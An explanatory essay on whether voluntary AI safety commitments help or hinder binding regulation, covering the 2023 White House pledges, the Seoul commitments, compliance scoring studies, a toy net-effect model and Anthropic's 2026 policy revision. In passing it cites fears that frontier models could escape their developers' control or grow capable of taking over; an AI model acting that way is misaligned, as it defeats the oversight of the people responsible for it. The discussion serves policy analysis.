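# Do weak AI safety commitments help or hinder serious risk reduction?

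## What is a weak commitment, and why do people disagree about its effect?

Since 2023, AI companies and governments have made a series of safety pledges, many of which require little of the signer or can't be enforced. Critics think these pledges replace binding rules and reassure a public that has good reason to worry. Defenders think they reduce some risk now and become the basis for stronger rules later.

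Most of the pledges concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. People fear that these models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or could escape their developers' control. A typical example is the set of eight commitments that seven US companies made to the White House in July 2023, which the law firm DWT summarizes in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous flaws (red teaming) and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound, publish what each major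 new model can and cannot do, and prioritize research on harms to society. Finally, they promised to build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer detection, which they presumably already wanted to do.

A commitment is weak if it asks for little beyond what the signer would do anyway, or if nobody can check or enforce it. A commitment is voluntary if the law sets no penalty for breaking it. People often treat the two words as synonyms, and a fair amount of the confusion in this debate starts there. (Self-regulation, another term that turns up constantly, means rules that an industry writes and applies to itself.)

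### Four properties of a commitment

It helps to judge a pledge or law on four things separately: how much it requires, how precisely it is worded, who checks compliance, and what follows a breach. Political scientists have long separated the features of treaties in a similar way. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) rated international agreements on obligation (whether they legally bind the parties), precision, and delegation (whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply the rules), each of which can vary independently. They left the substance of the rules out of the rating because a declaration with no legal force can contain the same promises as a treaty.

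A commitment's depth is how far it requires its members to depart from what they would have done without it. The idea comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), who argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states often comply with treaties because they wrote them to demand little. The July 2023 promise to test models also demanded little. Slaughter and May, another law firm, pointed out in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies already tested their models before release. A signer could keep that promise fully without changing anything, so a high compliance score shows little unless we know the commitment's depth.

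The testing promise was also imprecise, since it did not specify what the testing would involve or who would do it. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, points out that nothing in the text connected test results to the decision to release. On a literal reading, a company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway, and still have kept its word.

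A 2026 case is an extreme example of a commitment that is hard to check. In August, the White House met the leading developers to discuss a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models before release. The White House had no plans to publish the text, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Government reviewers may learn a good deal under such an arrangement, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept the terms because they do not know what the terms are.

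Breaking a voluntary commitment usually has no formal consequences. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example of a safety framework, a company's published policy on the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that when Anthropic revised the policy in May 2025, in ways that outside observers described as weakening it, no external body could object or impose consequences. Voluntary commitments still carry some legal risk. DWT observed that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has treated broken public promises as deceptive business practice. Wildeford adds in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, that courts judge negligence partly by what similar companies do, so skipping a safety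 practice that most of an industry has voluntarily adopted can count against a company. But someone has to suffer harm and sue first, so this offers little protection when the harm is a catastrophe.

Because these properties vary separately, a voluntary pledge can be demanding. In 2018, after its staff protested over the military programme Project Maven, Google announced that it would no longer develop AI for weapons or surveillance. That closed off a line of business which rivals remained free to pursue, and no law required it. (Google dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics, as Wildeford recounts.)

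A binding law can require very little. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes its obligations as principles that each state puts into effect through domestic law, with a choice over the private sector. Private companies build nearly all frontier AI, so a state could ratify the treaty and leave those companies working much as before.

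Some critics go further than calling a pledge weak and call it performative, meaning that the signer made it mainly to be seen making it. Outsiders can't observe motives, and a sincere chief executive can sign the same text as one who wants a good headline, so the charge has to rest on the pledge's terms and the signer's later conduct. The terms show whether the pledge required anything new and whether anybody could identify a breach. The most important conduct is what the signer does once the promise costs money, and whether it supports or fights a law that would make the promise binding. Terms and conduct can conflict. Google's 2018 promise looks serious on its terms, but much less so given Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion contract with Israel that followed in 2021.

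### Displacement and the stepping-stone effect

The dispute is mostly about how a weak pledge affects later measures. Displacement, also called crowding out, occurs when a weak measure makes a stronger one less likely, while the stepping-stone effect occurs when a weak measure makes a stronger one more likely. Displacement is unrelated to federal preemption, in which a US federal law overrides state laws.

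Displacement might work through legislators, the public or campaigners. A senator who would rather not vote on an AI bill can point to a signed pledge and call the matter settled. People who hear that the companies have promised to behave may stop asking for more. Campaigners have limited staff, and may spend hours policing a pledge when they could be working for a law. Two letters from September 2026 offer limited evidence about this last route. On 9 September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, asked the President only to publish the voluntary framework that companies had discussed in August. A week later, ARI (2026) and allied groups wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for mandatory standards. ARI could evidently do both, but we can't know what else it would have done with the time it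 spent on the first letter.

The stepping-stone effect also has several possible routes:

- Shared definitions. The July 2023 text had to specify which models it covered, and it settled on those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A later statute can borrow such wording or improve on it.
- New institutions. Five days after the July 2023 announcement, four of the seven signers launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for working out common safety practices, as Ee and O’Brien report.
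- Habits of disclosure. A company that already publishes safety reports has less to lose from a law that requires them, and its rivals' silence becomes easier to notice.
- Codification, in which legislators write an existing practice into law. Wildeford gives aviation as the model: airlines adopted safety standards through their own associations, and formal federal rules later built on them.

Wildeford concedes that aviation had decades to turn practices into law. If AI capabilities change greatly within two or three years, a similarly slow process may finish too late, even if every step works.

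Few critics claim displacement outright. Most make the milder complaint that pledges are not enough, which could be true even if pledges do no harm. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 leaves them free to define their own oversight. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that voluntary governance formalises what willing companies already do and sets minimum standards that bind only them. ARI and its allies called recent voluntary commitments "a step forward" but insisted that independent audits must be mandatory.

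The charge of "safety washing" comes closer to the displacement argument. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, made it against the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that, without enforceable standards, promises to label AI-generated content risk signalling safety while delivering little of it. A false signal of safety could calm a legislature or the public, so this is an argument for the first half of displacement. The second half, that people who receive the signal then demand less, needs separate evidence.

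Defenders also want different things. Wildeford likes voluntary commitments as an early stage on the way to binding rules, and thinks stronger measures will be necessary soon. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the September 2026 accord in many ways a positive step, but for a rather different reason, describing it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters after the signing that "this is a start". In an academic defence, *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue that softer agreements have significant advantages and that states, firms and activists often prefer them.

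Soon after the first White House pledges, Ee and O'Brien wrote that it remained to be seen whether the pledges would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

### The arithmetic of a net effect

The disagreement can be put into a short formula. Suppose a strong measure, such as a binding law with inspections, would remove a share D of some risk, and the pledge alone would remove a smaller share d. Let p0 be the chance of getting the strong measure if nobody makes the pledge, and p1 the chance if somebody does. With the pledge, the world gets D with probability p1 and otherwise falls back on d. Without it, the world gets D with probability p0 and otherwise nothing. The pledge's net effect is the difference:

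net effect = p1·D + (1 − p1)·d − p0·D

In an example with invented numbers, the strong measure would remove 40% of the risk, the pledge removes 2%, and the chance of getting the strong measure without the pledge is 30%. The expected reduction without the pledge is 30% of 40%, or 12% of the risk. Whether the pledge helps depends on p1, the chance of getting the strong measure with the pledge.

| Chance of the strong measure with the pledge (p1) | From the strong measure | From the pledge | Without the pledge | Net effect |
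|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.0 | 1.5 | 12.0 | −0.5 |
| 26.3% | 10.5 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 30% | 12.0 | 1.4 | 12.0 | +1.4 |
| 35% | 14.0 | 1.3 | 12.0 | +3.3 |

If the pledge doesn't change the chance of a law, it is worth 1.4 points. If it lowers that chance from 30% to about 26.3%, the benefit disappears, and if it raises the chance by five points, the benefit more than doubles. A small change in the odds of strong rules can therefore outweigh everything the pledge does directly, so two people who agree about what a pledge achieves today can still disagree about whether it was a good idea.

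The result depends heavily on the pledge's depth. If the pledge removed 10% of the risk, with the other numbers as before, p1 could fall to about 6.7% before the pledge did net harm. A demanding voluntary commitment can therefore do net good despite a good deal of displacement, but if d is zero, any displacement is a net loss.

The direct effect might even be negative. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a chain in which one company builds a general-purpose model, another adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. Both can invest in safety, which brings in the revenue in the simplest version of this setup. If the regulator sets a low minimum safety level for the adapter alone, the first company can cut its own safety spending because it knows the law will force the adapter to make up the shortfall.

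A toy case of the simplest version of their model, with a fixed revenue split, shows how regulation can lower safety. Revenue equals the final level of safety, the companies split it evenly, and each pays half the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, each adds 0.5, so final safety is 1, and the first company earns 0.5 minus a cost of 0.125, or 0.375. Suppose the law now requires the adapter to reach 0.8. If the first company adds nothing, the adapter has to supply all 0.8 itself, and it stays in the market because it still makes a small profit. The first company then collects 0.4 at no cost, which is more than the 0.375 it earned before. Final safety falls from 1 to 0.8 even though both companies obey the law.

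The model covers binding rules, so it does not show that pledges backfire in this way. But it gives a reason not to assume that weak commitments are harmless, and it shows that the effect of a duty depends on who bears it as well as how demanding it is.

The formula leaves out a pledge's effects on the timing and content of a law. A pledge could delay a law without preventing it, which would be a loss if the dangerous years fell within the delay. Lawmakers could also copy the pledge's softer wording. If that meant the law in the invented example removed 36% of the risk instead of 40%, and the chance of a law stayed at 30%, the net gain would shrink from 1.4 points to 0.2.

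The quantity p0 is the hardest to estimate because it describes what would have happened without the commitment, which the sequence of events alone cannot establish. When a law follows a pledge, the pledge may have helped it pass, or public alarm may have produced both. When no law follows, the pledge may have blocked one, or the law may never have had the votes.

### The main AI pledges, July 2023 to September 2026

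- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make eight commitments to the White House.
- 12 September 2023: Eight more companies join, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announces.
- September 2023: Canada issues a voluntary code of conduct for developers and managers of advanced generative AI.
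- October 2023: The G7 countries agree the Hiroshima code, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* counts as eleven voluntary commitments for developers.
- 1–2 November 2023: Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park, and the governments issue a declaration.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) records.
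- February 2025: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 release safety frameworks around the Paris summit.
- February 2026: The New Delhi summit adds another round of non-binding promises.
- 4 August 2026: The White House and leading developers meet over the unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models, which Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, describes as voluntary.
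- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House accord, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

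## Do AI companies keep their voluntary commitments?

Companies can show that they have done about half of what they promised the White House in 2023, but the share varies widely between companies, and outsiders can't tell whether several of the promises were kept. The most detailed check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all 16 companies that signed, including Apple, which joined only in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text, then looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

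The companies earned an average of 53% of the points, based on the company-by-company table (the abstract gives 52%). OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September.

The scores also vary a lot between promises. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which a company selling models would probably do anyway. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

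In the abstract's headline results, companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. The table again gives different figures, with an average of 23% and ten companies at zero. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets full marks by default in the table because, as far as the authors know, it doesn't build frontier models.

Companies received default credit for promises that did not apply to them, which raised their scores. Anthropic received four of its 24 points for watermarking sound and images, which its models did not produce, and Palantir received seven of its 14 points for inapplicable promises. Without these indicators, Anthropic's score falls from 80% to 77% and Palantir's from 47% to 30%. Default credit also helps explain why watermarking was the best-kept promise, at 92%.

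### What a point means

One indicator, for example, covered internal red-teaming, which a company's own staff carry out. To earn the point, a company had to distinguish this work from testing by outsiders and show that it covered at least misuse, risks to society and national security. Two of the authors searched the company's documents and scored it independently, each supplying a source and a quotation. Overall, they agreed on 363 of 480 scores (about 76%), and the full team settled the rest by discussion.

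OpenAI passed because the published safety report for its o1 model describes internal testing in all the required areas. Amazon passed because it described manual red-teaming by its staff. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got zero, because nothing it published showed that they covered the required risks. Adobe tested its image generator, Firefly, but got zero for much the same reason. So a zero can mean either that a company did no testing or that it described its testing too vaguely.

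A full score doesn't show that a company tested its models well. OpenAI earned all three red-teaming points, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the pledges, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had squeezed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower told the Post. That account could not have lowered OpenAI's score, because Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports and assessed o1, which they treated as the company's flagship, instead of GPT-4o.

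Loose wording makes some promises easy to keep. The companies had agreed to reward outsiders who report weaknesses in their AI systems. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies' safety work, told Transformer that a reward scheme that excludes many problems with the models "arguably complies with the commitment". The schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's scheme excluded all problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues gave the scheme both points. If careful assessors can't agree on whether a company kept a promise, the promise was probably too vague to enforce.

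### Disclosure, conduct and effect

A disclosure score is a poor guide to a company's conduct, whether the score is high or low. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero on another may still have privately done exactly what it promised. This is most likely for weight security, because companies have strong commercial reasons to guard weights they haven't released and good reasons not to tell thieves how they do it. The very low score there may reflect secrecy more than neglect, though outsiders have no way to check.

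It is similarly hard to tell whether companies have kept their promise to share information about dangers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, later agreed to tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum announced that its members had done so. It did not say which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident they had reported, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

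It is even unclear which models the White House pledges covered. The July 2023 version covered only models beyond the industry's frontier, while the September version covered any model more powerful than the same company's previous best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship regardless, which seems a sensible way to judge whether the company followed the spirit of the pledge. But a July signer whose models never led the industry could argue that it had committed to very little, so a low score doesn't establish that it broke its pledge.

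Even with perfect information about companies' conduct, we wouldn't know what they would have done without the pledge. Early signers scored higher than late signers, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the promises better suited the early group's existing business. The gap could also reflect the early group's extra time under the pledge, but every company except Apple had at least 15 months before the scoring.

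The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%. Inflection, the only July signer outside the Forum, scored 37%, which is below the average for the September group, so signing early doesn't seem to predict much on its own. Forum membership predicts a lot, but we can't tell from a single round of scores whether this is because the Forum helps companies comply or because the companies that join are large, well staffed and already interested in safety.

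To measure the commitments' effect properly, someone would have had to record each company's practices before July 2023 and compare the changes with those at similar companies that didn't sign. As a simpler step for future pledges, Wang and colleagues recommend that each company publish what it has done about each promise six months after signing, partly to clarify what it changed because of the commitment. Companies would be assessing themselves, but a regulator or journalist could at least check specific claims.

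### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, went further than the White House text by tying the release of models to test results. Signers promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for "intolerable" risk. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, they also promised not to develop or deploy models beyond those thresholds. The main weakness was that each company would choose its own thresholds.

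Signers also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes had taken part in testing. Four leading developers had already agreed at the Bletchley summit six months earlier to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

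Companies had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one when they signed. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 published theirs around the deadline, and xAI released a draft. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, count twelve signers that eventually published: those eight, plus Cohere, Magic, Naver and Nvidia. In an updated version of their paper from early 2026, about a year after the deadline, they name six that still had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu. (Two of the original 16 signers, IBM and Samsung, appear on neither list.)

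Failing to publish a framework is an unusually clear breach, since anyone can check whether the document exists. These six companies have faced no obvious consequences for it. Most of them are not the companies that worry people most, but Mistral is Europe's leading developer and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is one of China's.

The most public dispute concerns Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer explains how it built and tested a model. Google described the model as its most capable yet, and Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) pointed out that the company had promised the White House a report for every major release more powerful than the state of the art. Google did not publish its safety information until weeks after the launch.

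That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its international safety pledges (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The signers, including former defence secretary Des Browne, said the release "sets a dangerous precedent", according to TIME. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that outside testers such as the UK's institute had checked the model.

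Google could argue that it had kept to the letter of its pledges, because it did eventually report and had labelled the March version "experimental", a category that the pledges did not address. But a safety report is most useful before the public gets the model, when it might still affect the decision to release, so the parliamentarians seem to have had the better case on the purpose of the pledges. No one had the authority to settle the dispute.

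xAI's conduct is harder to defend. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, although its own framework promised to share evaluation results, Stelling and colleagues note. The draft framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and when the final framework appeared in August, those thresholds were gone. Perhaps xAI had honest technical doubts about its first numbers. From outside, though, this looks the same as moving a limit because a product had crossed it.

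### What the 2026 ratings add

A company can publish a framework without committing to anything in it. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, judged the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is in charge. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

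The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%. No company scored above 25% for saying how much risk it would accept, and companies often used words like "severe" without defining them, which lets them decide later what they meant.

These scores are very low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Frontier AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that aviation built up over decades. A fairer comparison may be with what other AI companies already promise. A company that copied the best existing provision among the twelve on each criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median.

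The scores have two further limits. They rate the text of a framework, not whether the company follows it, so a company could score well with a good framework it doesn't follow. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The authors disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score so that readers can check it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, assesses companies more broadly. Its July 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including tests of their models, whistleblower policies, lobbying and military work. Staff compiled evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most, and the institute averaged their grades.

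Several companies appear in more than one of these assessments. In the table, the first column of scores shows the share of White House indicators each company met by the end of 2024. The second shows a rating of the text of its safety framework, and the last shows its overall grade in July 2026, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | White House indicators met | Framework score | Overall grade |
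|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google / Google DeepMind | Yes | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | Did not sign | No framework | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Did not sign | No framework | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | Did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | Did not sign | No framework | F (0.47) |
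| Mistral | Yes | Did not sign | No framework | F (0.33) |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because the first reflects whether there is any evidence of the practices it promised, while the second compares its framework with mature risk management. Quoting either score as "the compliance rate" omits most of the relevant information.

The ratings roughly agree on which companies are ahead, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the ratings are not fully independent. For its section on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence, and its own reviewers did only the grading. The institute's grades also reflect some of its views about what companies should do. Two of its indicators have little to do with whether a company kept its Seoul commitments: whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on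 developing superintelligence, and whether it answered the institute's survey.

Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and Alibaba didn't, but they got nearly the same grade. The Future of Life Institute attributes both ratings largely to Chinese regulation, which would explain why they are so similar. Mistral also signed, and it came last. Two non-signers are too few for a statistical test, but the grades give no evidence that signing by itself makes a company safer.

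The overall grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell from the previous edition in winter 2025, and only Meta's rose. The two editions aren't fully comparable, because the institute added indicators on military work and serious incidents. Its reviewers also criticised four of the leading companies for weakening earlier promises to pause, which can't be detected by counting published documents.

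### How large is the direct effect?

The direct effect of a pledge, d in the earlier formula, depends on three things:

d = R × c × a

Here R is the share of risk that the promised practices would remove if every signer adopted them in full, c is how fully the signers do adopt them, and a is the fraction of that adoption caused by the pledge. Wang and colleagues' 53% is a rough estimate of c, uncertain because it counts disclosures, and it doesn't measure a.

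Suppose, with invented numbers, that full adoption would remove 10% of the risk. If the pledge caused all of the 53% compliance, d would be 5.3%. If companies would have done four-fifths of it without the pledge, d drops to about 1.1%. For d to reach the 2% used in the earlier net-effect example, the pledge would need to have caused almost two-fifths of the compliance.

The promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 probably changed their behavior little. The companies already tested their models and described their capabilities, and they had business reasons to protect themselves from hackers. The promises are more likely to have influenced OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, since a company gains less commercially from letting a government examine its models. But the two companies might have made those agreements anyway.

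There is better evidence that the Seoul pledge had an effect. Nine companies that had no framework at the time of the summit later published one, several of them within weeks of the deadline, so the deadline probably played a part. European rules then in preparation may also have pushed some of them to publish. However, the nine companies' frameworks average only 16% on Stelling and colleagues' scale, compared with 29% for the three companies that already had one. The pledge probably did lead companies to write frameworks, but those frameworks committed them to little, so R was small.

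Averages across signers also don't account for how much risk each company poses. Most of the catastrophic risk comes from the few companies with the most capable models. Those companies mostly did best in the White House scoring, so c is higher where it matters most. They are also the most likely to have acted without being asked, which lowers a. On balance, d looks positive but small, probably nearer 1% than 5% if the promised practices are worth 10%, and more of it seems to come from the Seoul commitments than from the White House ones.

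## What happens when keeping a safety promise becomes costly?

Most of the promises covered so far are easy to keep. Safety frameworks contain a harder one, which is to stop work on a model if the company can't make it safe. The best-documented case is Anthropic's. The company applied the safeguards it had promised while the burden was manageable, but in February 2026 it withdrew its general promise to stop, which it had never had to keep. That November it delayed a new model anyway, and described the delay as voluntary.

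### How an if-then commitment works

The promise to stop is an if-then commitment. If tests show that a model has a particular dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place or pause. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives a standard definition. METR wanted each developer to state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point continuing would be too dangerous. It thought good policies of this kind would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe if most developers adopted them, but it expected voluntary commitments to fall short.

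Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models (Anthropic, 2026). ASL-3, for example, mainly concerns models that could help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It requires filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and tighter protection of model weights. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's original wording, in which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models improve faster than its safeguards.

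Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. When it could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution, and it says the policy pushed it to build better filters. So the commitment seems to have worked as intended at least once. But the company also says it could meet ASL-3 on its own and at a reasonable cost.

### The 2023 dispute

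In autumn 2023, people who worried about AI catastrophe disagreed sharply about whether these policies would help. *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) made the most optimistic case. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, disclosed that he had helped draft its policy. He thought campaigners for an AI pause had no clear demand, whereas an if-then policy specifies when to stop and what must change before work resumes.

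Hubinger also thought such promises were easier to get before keeping them required a sacrifice, because companies are much more willing to give up value they might have in future than value they already have. Hubinger described one way things could then go well, without predicting that they would. Once perhaps 80% of companies had accepted safety standards and the rest had not, governments could easily solve the remaining problem by turning the company policies into binding regulation. By the time models might be capable of taking over, either researchers would understand them well enough to verify that they were safe, or the rules would block further scaling.

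Paul Christiano, who had been refining and advocating the idea, defended it with more qualifications. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he estimated that a very good policy, effectively implemented, might cut risk tenfold, though he explained in the discussion that he was imagining international regulation as well. He thought Anthropic's existing policy made a pause more likely if the company couldn't get protections ready in time. He also expected company policies to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have "significant reservations" if he expected the opposite. He saw a weakness in Anthropic's ability to change its policy with its own board's approval, without effective independent oversight.

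Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards, objected in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) that the policies never stated how much risk was acceptable. For example, Anthropic called one danger "unlikely", which could mean one in ten or one in a thousand. He expected companies not to adopt ambitious policies without government intervention. He also doubted supporters' claim that later versions would be stricter, because he knew of no industry that had raised its ambitions so much within a few years, and aviation had done it over decades, after crashes.

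Campos's most important objection was to what he called the white knight clause, which lets a company continue with a dangerous model if it believes that worse companies would otherwise get ahead. He pointed out that every leading AI company thinks it's one of the good ones, so they could all use the exception. Anthropic's policy had only a weak version, but he worried that others were promoting the clause.

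Hubinger replied that Campos had mostly shown that current policies were insufficient, which nobody disputed. He thought the key question was whether early rules make better rules easier to pass later. He believed they did, and expected many political opportunities as AI became more important to the economy.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The earlier text had described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept risks acceptable. In version 3.0, Anthropic turned the stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry and wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The table draws on version 3.0 and on a comparison in Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written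 for GovAI.

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic pauses training and deployment | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Competitors are less careful | Strict safeguards apply, but Anthropic may loosen them | Weaker safeguards apply, and Anthropic strengthens them if it has a clear lead or all close rivals are careful |
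| State hackers might steal the weights | Anthropic commits to stronger security at higher capability levels | Anthropic recommends that security to the industry |
| A model could automate AI research | Anthropic makes a case that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | Anthropic recommends that developers make such a case |
| The public wants to know the risks | Anthropic reports on individual models | Anthropic also publishes an overall risk report every three to six months |

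Anthropic's old promise to pause was less firm than many people thought. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund note that many readers still thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them. By 2026, the kind of exception that worried Campos had become normal.

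Anthropic's main reason for the change was that if one company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that isn't enough to show they are dangerous, and longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results about models that were out of date by the end. Finally, a single company can't provide some of the safeguards. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

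The last two reasons explain why the safeguards are difficult, but not why a company should carry on without them. The old policy was to pause if safeguards weren't ready. So the case for dropping the pause rests almost entirely on the first reason, that the world is safer if Anthropic keeps up. That could be true, but it's the white knight argument, and Anthropic's rivals can make it too. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen".

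Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) relayed one worry: "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also thought a real pause would have been a credible warning that might have pushed governments to act, and that a report admitting to high risk wouldn't get the same reaction. They added that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

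They still came to support the revision, on balance. They thought Anthropic could otherwise have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and used the exception when needed. The second option would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Admitting the constraint seemed better to them than either. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and if they were right, the revision reduced safety less than the change in wording suggests.

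### How the 2023 predictions turned out

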